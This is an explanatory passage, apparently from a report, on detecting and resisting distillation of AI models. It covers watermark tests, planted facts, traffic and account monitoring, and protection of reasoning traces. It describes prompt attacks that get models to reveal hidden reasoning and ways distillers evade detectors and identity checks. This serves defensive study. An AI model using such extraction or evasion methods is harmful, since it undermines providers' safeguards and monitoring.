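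The researchers fine-tuned the same base model twice, once on marked text and once on unmarked text from the same teacher. Subtracting the direction of change that came from learning the task left a small remainder that only the watermark could explain. Moving the student's weights a little along this remaining direction erased the watermark signal, but moving them much further along the task direction did not. The researchers describe the student's weights as lying in a long, narrow basin that is hard to leave without knowing the key.

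An outside investigator can't see the weights, so the test estimates the direction from text in four steps.

1. **Collect answers.** The provider picks a subject in which it suspects copying, such as mathematics, and sends the suspect 1,900 questions. It also has its own model answer 512 other questions under the real key, and then under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.

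2. **Turn the answers into gradients.** The provider takes a small model that has no connection with the watermark, called the probe. For each question $x$ and answer $y$, it computes how the probe's adjustable weights $\theta$ would have to change to make the answer more likely:

$$g(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The provider averages these changes, without ever making them, over the suspect's answers to get $\Delta_{\text{sus}}$ and over its own model's answers under each key $k$ to get $\Delta_k$.

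3. **Remove what all the answers share.** The averages look alike at first, because every answer contains step-by-step mathematics. The researchers therefore computed the same gradients for 43 ordinary models and found the 100 directions that accounted for most of the variation. With these directions as the columns of $U$, they removed them from every average:

$$\tilde\Delta = (I - UU^\top)\,\Delta$$

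4. **Rank the real key among the decoys.** For each key, the provider computes the cosine between the suspect's remainder and the key's remainder, $S(k) = \cos(\tilde\Delta_{\text{sus}}, \tilde\Delta_k)$, which is higher when they point in more similar directions. If $k^*$ is the real key and $k_1, \dots, k_M$ are the decoys, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : S(k_j) \ge S(k^*)\}}{M+1}$$

If the real key scores higher than all 999 decoys, $p$ is 1/1,000. If nine decoys score at least as high as the real key, $p$ is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's answers in this subject contain no information about the real key. If so, the real key is one of 1,000 random keys and is equally likely to have any rank.

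Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models for each of three watermark settings. The students came in 24 types, from 135 million to 8.2 billion weights, and had all learned mathematics from a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The table shows the share of students each test detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Preceding tokens used by the watermark | Basin test | Older token test |
|---|---|---|
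| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

These averages include students that hardly learned anything. In the hardest setting, the basin test detected 92% of the students based on Qwen3-8B-Instruct, which solved about 90% of the problems in GSM8K, but only 4% of those based on the smallest SmolLM2 base model, which solved about 1%. Exceptions included the base version of Qwen3-8B, which solved 87% of the problems but was detected only 24% of the time.

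Detection was also easier in the default experiment because the investigator used the same system prompt the student had seen in training. With a different prompt, detection among one group of students in the hardest setting fell from 88% to 45%. When the researchers tested students trained on mathematics with programming questions, they detected none of them at the 0.1% rate. A negative result therefore applies only to the subject the investigator tested.

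The share of training data that is watermarked matters even more. In the hardest setting, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training traces carried the watermark. In the same setting, it caught over 90% of student models when at least 75% of the traces did, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A company that collects data from several teacher models might well have a watermarked share near 10%.

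Further training on clean text can also hide the signal from an investigator who has only API access. In the easiest setting, the basin test had caught every student of one type at a false-positive rate of 1%. After those students trained on 1,900 unmarked traces about programming and science, the test caught only 1% of them, no better than chance. It caught 16% after they trained on multilingual mathematics. The older token test caught 15% and 34%, respectively. Reinforcement learning left the students easy to detect in this setting.

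The watermark was still in the weights. A test that ran the weights on the text from the original distillation identified 82% of the students after the first kind of further training and 97% after the second. A provider whose model had been distilled would have that text in its logs, although it wouldn't know which parts the rival had kept. It would also need the suspect's weights, but several of the companies that American providers accuse, including Moonshot, publish theirs. The weakness of the API test therefore matters less for those companies' open models than for closed ones.

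### How an innocent model can fail

The basin test's false-positive rate is an average over randomly chosen keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time. Chang and colleagues tested 1,000 keys on models that had not been trained on watermarked text, using a threshold that should flag 5% of them. The median key flagged 4.3%, and the worst flagged between 23% and 26%, depending on the watermark setting. Chance alone would produce a worst case of about 13.5% in a sample of this size, so some keys do seem to flag such models too often. A provider can check its own key by testing it on models built before it started watermarking, which can't have learned from marked text.

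Unmarked text from the same teacher can also raise the false-positive rate slightly. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports an experiment on a watermark that stays with a model when someone steals its weights. Students trained on text from the marked model picked up the watermark. Control students, trained on text from a clean version of the same model, were flagged slightly more often than the intended 1%. The paper recommends including such control students when setting the threshold.

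Even a well-calibrated test produces false accusations if someone runs it on enough models. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 models, ten of which trained on its outputs. In the hardest setting, the basin test caught 80% of students at a false-positive rate of 5%. At those rates, it would flag about eight of the ten students and 50 of the other models, so only 14% of its accusations would be right. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would catch only four or five students but wrongly flag about one other model, so roughly 82% of its accusations would be right. If a provider tests a single company's model because its logs already gave it reason to suspect that company, a positive result is much more likely to be right.

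A watermark can also be present for reasons other than adversarial distillation. Other developers may accidentally collect marked text from the web. Such text probably makes up too small a share of most training sets at present to trigger the basin test, but it could be concentrated in a specialised subject. A developer may also have trained on an open model without knowing that its makers had distilled Claude. And if a company relays requests to Claude, its answers carry Claude's watermark without any training. The mark should be much stronger in relayed answers than in a student model's text, so an ordinary watermark detector could help distinguish them.

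### Which Claude text carries a watermark

In July 2026, Anthropic signed a European Union code of practice on marking AI-generated content. Models it has launched since 2 August carry a text watermark from the start, and it has been adding the watermark to older ones. By early December, the list of watermarked models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* had grown to 19, including every version of Fable and Mythos and models as old as Opus 3. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes certain sampling settings. The list doesn't include the dates when the older models started to carry the watermark.

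Most of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed came too early for its text watermark to be in the outputs. The traffic totals in its September report end in July, and in mid-August Anthropic was still describing the watermark as a feature of future models. Testing for it therefore can't show whether those exchanges helped to train Qwen or Kimi K3. It may be more useful for models that come out in 2027. The prospects are less clear for OpenAI's models, because Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was concentrating on images and audio rather than text.

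Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The key and a few preceding words determine the random numbers that settle close choices between words. Chang and colleagues included SynthID among the watermarks they tested. In the hardest setting, the basin test detected 78% of the students at the 0.1% rate. However, those students had trained only on watermarked mathematics, and Anthropic hasn't said how many preceding words its version uses.

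Watermarking works less well when the model has little choice of words. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, and programming is one of the abilities that distillers most want. Text that Claude has only corrected may also carry too little to detect, so Zhipu, which mostly used Claude to clean up existing text, might leave little trace. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and a grade involves hardly any choice of words. A student model could therefore gain a good deal from Claude's corrections or grades without any watermark test detecting it.

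The watermark also contains no information about the customer. If it turned up in a rival's model, it would show that Claude's text had been used in training, but the provider would have to use its logs to identify the accounts that had supplied it.

### Planted knowledge

A provider could also plant something distinctive in its answers and check whether it turns up in a rival's model. Mapmakers have long done this with streets that don't exist. If a provider plants 20 invented facts, and a model that had never seen them would guess each one right 1% of the time, that model would get three or more right in about one test in a thousand. A high score shows only that the suspect model probably encountered the facts somewhere, so the test is spoiled if anyone publishes them where the model could have learned them.

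*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a pattern planted in a model's answers to school mathematics questions. Student models trained on 1,000 of the model's answers and then answered 100 test questions. When none of the training answers concerned mathematics, none of the test answers showed the pattern. With 50 mathematics answers in the training data, 57 test answers showed it, well above the threshold of 22 for claiming ownership. With 800, the number rose to 93. Answers to general questions never showed the pattern. This method needed a much smaller share of marked data than the basin test, but only because all the mathematics came from the marked model, so a rival that trained on mathematics answers from several models would be harder to catch.

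Honest customers may read and believe invented facts. The honeypot in *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) avoids this problem by using facts that are true but useless. It has a network of 1,500 topics per subject, filled with material such as obsolete medical theories. When a session looks like extraction, the system adds a mention of one of these topics to its normal answers. Software that chooses its next question based on the previous answer may follow the hint, and each topic leads to three more. The attacker uses up its limited queries on material that won't improve its model.

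Dai and Dong's honeypot lowered the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average when GPT-4.1 was the model under attack and a small Llama was the copy. They designed it to waste queries rather than to prove copying. True facts would be poor proof, since a model could have learned about obsolete medicine from a history book. An unusual selection or wording of those facts would be better evidence.

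Planted facts could link a rival's model to particular accounts, which neither the logs nor a shared watermark can do alone. A provider could give each suspicious group of accounts its own set of facts and see whether any set appeared in the rival's model. If one did, the provider would still have to rule out that the rival had bought the transcripts from somebody else.

### Detection and ability

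A positive test can show that a developer trained a model on another model's outputs, but not how much those outputs improved it. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that student models gained 10% to 15% on GSM8K from a teacher's reasoning traces, with no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked traces. A watermark test would detect only the students trained on watermarked traces, although both groups learned about equally well.

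The strength of the evidence doesn't indicate how much the student gained either. Chang and colleagues trained the same student, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, on marked traces from several teachers. The table shows how often the basin test detected the students in the hardest setting, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and how many percentage points they gained on two mathematics tests.

| Teacher | Students caught | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MATH-500 |
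|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 30% | 28.7 | 14.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 32.3 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 26.4 | 2.7 |

The test detected every student of the Llama teacher, even though those students had improved the least. It missed most students of gpt-oss-120B, whose teacher had raised their MATH-500 scores five times as much as the Llama teacher had raised its students' scores. These gains are measured against the untrained student, not one trained on the best other data, so they don't show how much the students gained beyond what that data would have given them.

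## Detecting extraction in API traffic

Provenance tests require a finished model, and by then the rival has already trained on the outputs. A provider that monitors its API traffic can act earlier, while the rival is still collecting data, but it has to distinguish people who are building a training set from customers who use the model a lot.

A single request is seldom enough to identify extraction. In its February disclosure, Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its insights with transparent reasoning, which any bank might send. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

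Legitimate customers can produce traffic that looks like extraction. An insurer that uses a model to summarise 50,000 claims a day sends requests that all cover one subject and follow one template. A research group that tests a model on a benchmark sends thousands of hard questions with known answers, and so does a distiller who plans to discard the wrong answers. The two differ in what they do with the outputs, which the provider can't see. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI at Nanyang Technological University, called the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "often blurry", according to TechInformed.

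Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are easier to distinguish from ordinary use, because few customers need a model's reasoning trace word for word. Anthropic has built classifiers to recognise them. In its September report, Anthropic describes a lab that sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A provider that notices such a trial run can block the techniques before the campaign starts. However, security researchers run similar trials to find and report weaknesses. A rival that only wants answers to programming tasks also has no need to send such requests.

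### Distances between queries

Early detectors looked for unusual statistical patterns in a client's queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for people copying image classifiers, who at the time had few real images and generated artificial ones to send. One method changed every pixel value in an existing image by the same amount, a tenth of the possible range, so each new image was about the same distance from its original.

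PRADA measures how far each new query $x_i$ is from the nearest earlier one:

$$d_i = \min_{j<i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

The researchers expected these distances to follow a bell curve for ordinary images, but artificial images make them bunch up. PRADA applies a standard statistical test of how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm when the fit is poor. It detected every extraction method published by then, with no false positives.

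That success depended on the artificial images. *D-ADD* (2025) describes a later method in which the copier queries a classifier of handwritten digits with real pictures of clothing. The pictures all come from one natural collection, so the distances between them look normal, and PRADA misses the attack. Someone distilling a language model can do the same with natural text, which is easy to find.

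*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested PRADA on text. PRADA flagged 49.0% of the extraction accounts and 51.6% of the harmless ones, so it was no better than chance. The paper also tested SEAT, a 2021 detector that looks for pairs of very similar queries within an account. SEAT flagged 15.0% of the extraction accounts and 14.3% of the harmless ones.

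### Comparing a batch with ordinary traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector tests whether a batch of incoming requests as a whole differs from the provider's usual traffic, rather than evaluating queries one at a time. The batch can come from one account or many.

A small language model first turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two requests about heart disease get similar lists. The detector then measures the similarity of any two embeddings $x$ and $y$ with a function called a kernel:

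$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The result is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on $\sigma$. (The researchers average the results for four values of $\sigma$.) If $X$ is a batch of $m$ ordinary requests and $Y$ a batch of $n$ incoming ones, the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the similarities within each batch with those between the batches:

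$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}$$

Suppose ordinary requests have an average similarity of 0.2 to each other. If the incoming requests are ordinary too, all three averages are 0.2, and the score is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. If the incoming requests all concern one subject, their average similarity to each other might be 0.5, while their similarity to ordinary requests stays at 0.2. The score is then 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3.

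The researchers compared 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores, so a provider needs no examples of extraction to set it. The detector flagged only 0.3% of harmless batches, rather than the expected 5%, probably because it averages each incoming batch's score over 20 comparisons. These averages vary less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

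The extraction queries came from four published methods and were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text from Wikipedia. The researchers paired them with 14 sets of ordinary queries, such as film reviews, news stories and medical questions from real chatbot conversations. Each batch had 1,500 requests. The table shows how often four detectors raised an alarm at each share of extraction queries. The researchers had adapted PRADA and SEAT to work on batches of text. The Mahalanobis detector scores each request by its distance from the centre of ordinary traffic.

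| Detector | None (false alarms) | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD is clearly the best of these, although Mahalanobis catches more of the most diluted batches at the price of many false alarms. Dilution weakens the MMD signal quickly. If a share $\rho$ of the batch consists of extraction queries and the rest is ordinary, then on average

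$$\text{MMD}^2_{\text{mixed}} = \rho^2 \, \text{MMD}^2_{\text{pure}}$$

When extraction queries make up 10% of a batch, the signal is one hundredth as large as in a batch made up entirely of them, and at 5% it is one four-hundredth as large.

A weak signal is easier to detect in a larger batch. On five of the pairings, when 10% of the requests in a batch were extraction queries, the detector caught 93.6% of 1,500-request batches but only 4.8% of 100-request batches. A distiller can split its requests across many accounts. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, the average account sent about 670 exchanges, less than half of a 1,500-request batch, so a provider would usually have to pool accounts for the detector to work well.

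Someone who knows about the detector can try to evade it by choosing queries that resemble ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of this on a task of judging whether film reviews were positive. When extraction queries made up 5% of the batch, detection fell from 84% to 70% for one version and 78% for the other. At 10% or more, detection stayed at 100%. The copied model's accuracy also fell from 76% to 67%, where guessing would give about 50%. This result comes from only one setting, and the researchers warn that a stronger attacker might avoid the loss of accuracy.

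### From the experiment to a real API

A large provider would probably see a false-alarm rate far above the experiment's 0.3%. In the experiment, the harmless test batches came from the same collection as the harmless batches used to set the threshold, but a real provider's new customers can send traffic that differs sharply from its usual mixture. If a hospital signs up and sends 100,000 medical notes, an MMD test would flag them, because it detects unusual traffic whether or not the cause is extraction.

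The provider also needs a reference collection of past traffic that it knows to be harmless. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of mixing extraction queries into this collection. With 1% contamination, the false-alarm rate did not change, but detection of batches with 5% extraction queries fell by about half. With 5% contamination, the detector flagged 63% of harmless batches and missed nearly all the batches with 5% extraction queries, because those now resembled the reference collection. Providers that have hosted distillation campaigns since at least 2024 can't easily be sure that their old traffic is free of extraction queries.

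Some extraction traffic consists of ordinary requests, such as those from real customers that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed to Claude. A detector that looks for unnatural queries would find little in these requests, but the way they reached Claude was much less ordinary than their content.

### Signals from accounts

Providers therefore also look at who sends requests and how. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, for throughput on the scale of a large business, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. A subscription usually has a flat monthly price and a usage limit that one person rarely reaches, so if 100 personal subscriptions all reach their limits every day, a company may be sharing them among its staff or programs. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale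 Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say StepFun pooled employees' accounts and spread its sessions across them.

SecureWorld also lists similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* adds accounts that log in from several network addresses and stay active around the clock, without the pauses a person would need.

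Each of these signals has innocent explanations. A start-up that tested its software elsewhere may reach full volume on its first day with a new provider. Scheduled programs run at night, and employees of one company may share a payment card. The agencies describe the volumes on single topics as "far exceeding legitimate use". That is fair for millions of queries but not for thousands, because the insurer sends more than that about its claims in a day. Security Affairs sensibly notes that one signal alone may mean nothing and that the agencies rely on the combination.

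Several signals together are weaker evidence than they seem when they have a common cause. Automation alone will often make an account run all night, reach its limit on the first day and send repetitive prompts, so those three signals together don't count for three times as much as one. A payment card that links the account to a known reseller is better evidence, because automation doesn't explain it.

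Volume per account is an especially unreliable sign of extraction. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 from each, which a provider might notice. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts over ten days. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, about as many as a casual chatbot user, and a provider could have detected the accounts only through the links between them.

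This is one reason Anthropic tries to attribute a network to an organisation before acting, instead of banning its accounts one at a time. Another is that resellers quickly replace banned accounts. A provider that waits until it knows the whole network can close all the accounts at once, but the distiller keeps collecting outputs in the meantime.

### How many flagged accounts are guilty

As with provenance tests, most flags can be wrong when distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts (an invented figure) and 24,000 of them, the number Anthropic reported in February, belong to distillation campaigns. A detector that flags 90% of these accounts and 1% of the others would flag 21,600 distillation accounts and 99,760 other accounts, so about 82% of its flags would be wrong.

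| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation accounts | 24,000 | 21,600 |
| Other accounts | 9,976,000 | 99,760 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 121,360 |

The share of flagged accounts that deserve it, known as the precision, is

$$\frac{21{,}600}{21{,}600 + 99{,}760} \approx 18\%$$

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban nearly five innocent customers for each distillation account. With a false-positive rate of 0.3%, like the one Liu and colleagues measured for harmless batches, the precision would still be only 42%. Reaching 90% would require a detector that flags at most about one in 4,200 innocent accounts.

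A flag from such a detector is a good reason to investigate an account further, but not to ban it. Suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged accounts, with the same error rates as the first but independent errors. It would flag 19,440 of the bad accounts and about 1,000 of the innocent ones, which raises the precision to 95%. However, the provider would now miss 19% of the bad accounts instead of 10%. In practice, the improvement would be smaller, because unusual traffic that triggers one detector often triggers another.

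Links between accounts help by identifying groups with a higher base rate of distillation. If half of the accounts that share a payment card with a known distillation account are also distilling, the original detector has a precision of about 99% within that group. A provider can reasonably ban accounts in the group on evidence that would be far too weak for a customer picked at random.

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters abused those routes most often.

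Determined intermediaries can get past these checks too. Lawfare reports that they generate fake identity documents and, if those fail, recruit people in low-income countries to complete verification in person. This makes each account more expensive, which matters to someone who needs thousands of them, but a well-funded company could probably afford the expense. The checks would also require all 99,760 innocent customers in the example above to prove who they are.

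### Traffic split among providers

A distiller can also spread its requests over several AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers, so that none of them sees much. Liu and colleagues' detector missed nearly everything when given small batches of requests, and fifteen services that each received 100 requests from the same operation would face the same problem. An organisation that could see all 1,500 requests would have a good chance of detecting the operation.

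Each provider may also see a different part of an operation. Anthropic says that Zhipu, before releasing GLM 5.3, extracted cybersecurity skills from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's responses. The other company would have seen many security puzzles, and Anthropic many grading tasks. The purpose is clear when the two sets of requests are viewed together, though each is fairly ordinary alone.

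Providers can share indicators with competitors, such as the network addresses, payment details and prompt templates of accounts they have already linked to a campaign, though they could hardly share all their customers' prompts. If OpenAI confirms that someone used a card to pay for distillation accounts, Anthropic can look for the same card without seeing anything OpenAI's customers wrote. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

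The American government wants AI companies to coordinate more on detecting extraction. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that the government planned to tell AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to Security Management. The September advisory calls for model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to correlate activity. SecureWorld points out that competing companies have no established way to do this, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise one or what legal protection participants would have.

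Sharing flags between providers also spreads mistakes. A customer wrongly flagged by one provider might lose access to several at once, even though the others have no evidence of their own. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing the reasons for a flag and how confident they are in it, and by doing their own check before acting on another company's flag.

### A theoretical limit

Karchmer (2022) showed that, if a cryptographic assumption holds, better statistics can't always be enough to prevent extraction. He studied "observational" defences, which look for extraction in the distribution of a client's queries. He called a defence complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse engineering the model. Under the assumption, he proved that no efficient observational defence can guarantee both for models simple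 enough to write as a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions.

The assumption is that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard. The task is to find a secret set of positions in a row of bits. The solver receives many random rows, each labeled odd or even according to the number of ones in the secret positions, but some of the labels are wrong. Simple algebra would reveal the secret if all the labels were correct, but cryptographers believe that the errors prevent any efficient program from finding it or even telling the labels from random ones.

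Karchmer showed that an attacker can hide what it is trying to learn. Its queries look like an honest client's to any efficient observer, but the attacker makes them with a secret that lets it combine the answers and learn the model. As long as the cryptographic assumption behind this method holds, no efficient defence can tell the two kinds of client apart, so blocking the attacker means turning honest clients away too.

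The theorem is weak evidence about how often today's detectors fail. Language models are far more complicated than small decision trees, and nobody has shown that a distiller could disguise useful programming prompts in this way. The proof also covers only what a defence can learn from queries, which is another reason to value account-level evidence such as a stolen payment card. But the theorem does rule out a general guarantee, so a provider that claims to catch all extraction by analysing prompts should have to explain which attackers its claim covers.

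*Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) analyses detectors that allow some false alarms. It derives upper bounds on the detection rates of monitors that look for similar queries, and characterises how those rates trade off against false positives. The attackers it considers query a model repeatedly to find inputs that fool it, rather than to copy it, but a provider trying to detect extraction faces the same choice of where to set the threshold.

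### Costs to customers and researchers

Monitoring works better when the provider collects more data about its customers, but this reduces their privacy. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced hidden checks for Chinese time zones, proxies and internet domains linked to Chinese AI companies, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. Anthropic withdrew them after a researcher discovered them and critics accused it of acting like Big Brother.

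Secrecy had a purpose, since a distiller who knows about a check can prepare for it. But the signals were weak. A time zone can't distinguish an engineer at DeepSeek from a tourist in Shanghai, and many people use proxies at work or for privacy. Customers who don't know about a check can't explain themselves or object to it. A reasonable compromise would have been to let an outside auditor review the checks confidentially.

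The investigations can also expose private information about people who never dealt with the provider. When Anthropic traced the relayed requests, it found conversations that users believed they were having with Kimi or DeepSeek. One engineer had revealed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Anthropic reasonably blames the companies that relayed the data, but its own staff evidently learned a good deal about these users too.

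Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their data, which makes extraction harder to detect. In a separate case about biological research, Anthropic found that a platform for scientists in unsupported regions had used a service with no data retention to hide the content of its requests. Anthropic concludes that providers need to retain some data to identify misuse. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want none kept, and a provider could instead offer these agreements only to organisations whose identity it has verified.

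Researchers are at particular risk of being falsely flagged because they send large benchmarks, probe for hidden reasoning and sometimes distil commercial models for academic work, all of which detectors look for. SecureWorld reports that the advisory recommends secretly degrading responses to suspected distillers, but says providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators if they change the responses those users receive. A provider can make that distinction only if it already knows who the researchers are. A graduate student who sends a thousand difficult questions from a personal account may get worse answers and unknowingly publish them as the model's normal performance.

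A wrongly banned customer at least knows about the ban and can appeal. Xataka reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of all kinds. If only 1% of those blocks were mistakes, 114,000 accounts would have been wrongly blocked, so the quality of the appeals process matters a good deal.

### Transcripts from legitimate use

All of this monitoring depends on the distiller, or someone working for it, sending the requests. That isn't the case with bought transcripts, such as SenseTime's. According to Anthropic, intermediaries often save exchanges without the users' knowledge. A legitimate customer could also sell its own exchanges.

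In these cases, the accounts may be genuine, the payments valid and the prompts written by many different people, so even a perfect detector of suspicious traffic would flag nothing. A provider can sometimes identify an unauthorised reseller from its accounts, and it can forbid licensed apps to sell conversations, but it can't see what happens to the text afterwards. It can still control what its responses contain.

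## Making outputs less useful for training

A provider decides what each response contains, so it could try to return answers that serve its customers but make poor training data. The argument that this won't work has three premises.

1. A provider has to return answers that customers can use.
2. If a customer can use an answer, a student model can usually learn from it.
3. The provider often can't tell a distiller from a customer.

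A provider can't serve its customers without also supplying distillers with training data. An engineer and a distiller both want a correct, well-explained solution to a programming problem. Jiang points out that distillation copies the mapping from prompts to responses, which is what customers pay for.

The second premise is only usually true because customers and distillers don't need exactly the same things. Few customers need a model's full reasoning or care which of two equally good words it picks, and most need far fewer answers than a distiller does. Providers can therefore withhold part of the output, alter it, or make it expensive to collect in bulk.

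### Withholding scores and reasoning

Providers lose little by withholding logits because most customers never look at token probabilities, though some developers use them, for instance to measure a model's confidence in a classification. Without these probabilities, a rival can't train a student model to match them directly or recover the teacher's last layer as Carlini and colleagues did. But Kim and Rush's student models learned well from text alone, so withholding logits does little to prevent distillation.

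Reasoning traces matter more because they can contain a lot that the final answer omits. In OpenAI's comparison, the student trained on exact traces usually beat the one trained on visible outputs after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it was ahead only at the largest computing budget. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the students' ExploitBench scores after reinforcement learning. ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known software flaws. With about 520,000 tokens, the student trained on exact traces scored 36.0% and the other 26.2%. With about 16,000 tokens, they scored 13.6% and 18.0%.

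Tom's Hardware explains that customers hold each reasoning trace only as an encrypted copy, which they send back with the next request so the provider doesn't have to store it. Customers can't read the copy, but the model can, so the provider also has to stop the model from repeating the trace.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, researchers found in mid-2026 that they could recover hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The magazine says the providers closed the flaw the researchers reported, but OpenAI had to fix a related one in October. OpenAI says the people behind the July campaign against it also obtained reasoning without breaking its encryption, by getting the model to reveal it.

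OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models tie each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it. OKDIARIO reports that if someone changes an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it, and that older models with weaker protection can no longer read the newer models' traces. Anthropic similarly prevents new API accounts from editing certain parts of an earlier conversation with its Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 models, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace.

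These restrictions inconvenience honest developers. Many programs shorten long conversations by summarizing old messages or trimming tool results. According to 日本時事新聞, doing this with the new OpenAI models makes them lose the reasoning that came after the changed messages and think again, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, or to use its own tool for shortening conversations, which keeps that reasoning.

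OpenAI also trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning. One set of classifiers checks incoming requests, and another checks the model's outputs, including the values it passes to other software, which could also reveal its reasoning.

### Tests of the protections

OpenAI tested these protections itself, using automated attackers based on six models. The attackers had access only to what an outside user would see, and they adapted to the responses. Some tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request and others from the current one. The table shows their average success rates.

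| Reasoning from | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| The current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement, but both the model and its safeguards changed, so the test can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has started applying some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra too.

If the rates apply to single attempts, an attacker seeking reasoning from earlier requests would have needed about two attempts per trace before the change and 500 after it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 1,000 traces, which would take about 500,000 attempts to collect at a success rate of 0.2%. A large company could manage that volume, since Alibaba sent Claude up to six times as many exchanges in a day. But extraction attempts are easier to recognise than ordinary requests, and OpenAI would have many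 chances to close the accounts over half a million attempts.

The average may also hide a weak point. If it weighted the six attackers equally, five could have failed every time while the sixth succeeded in 1.2% of attempts. Distillers don't have to use an average technique, and the lab that Anthropic caught testing thousands of techniques went on to use only the successful ones. The success rate of the best technique OpenAI's attackers found would therefore be more informative than the average.

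A system that refused every request would score 0% on this test, so it matters how many legitimate requests the safeguards block. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI has not published that figure.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The claim is about reasoning tokens. Distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, which also gives Anthropic's false-positive rate as less than 0.1%.

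Anthropic measured the reduction on its own platform and can count only the extraction it detects. If distillers found a method that escaped detection, the measured reduction would be larger than the real one. The figure also wouldn't include a rival that collects only Claude's answers to programming tasks.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a hypothetical provider handling 100 million requests a day would wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. This makes repeated attempts more expensive, but wrongly flagged customers can also be charged for answers they don't receive.

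Withholding a model's reasoning weakens the second premise because customers still get the answer, while distillers get less useful training data. But it can't refute the premise while the answers themselves remain useful. In work by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, for example, student models improved in mathematics after training on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from visible outputs.

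### Simple changes to the answers

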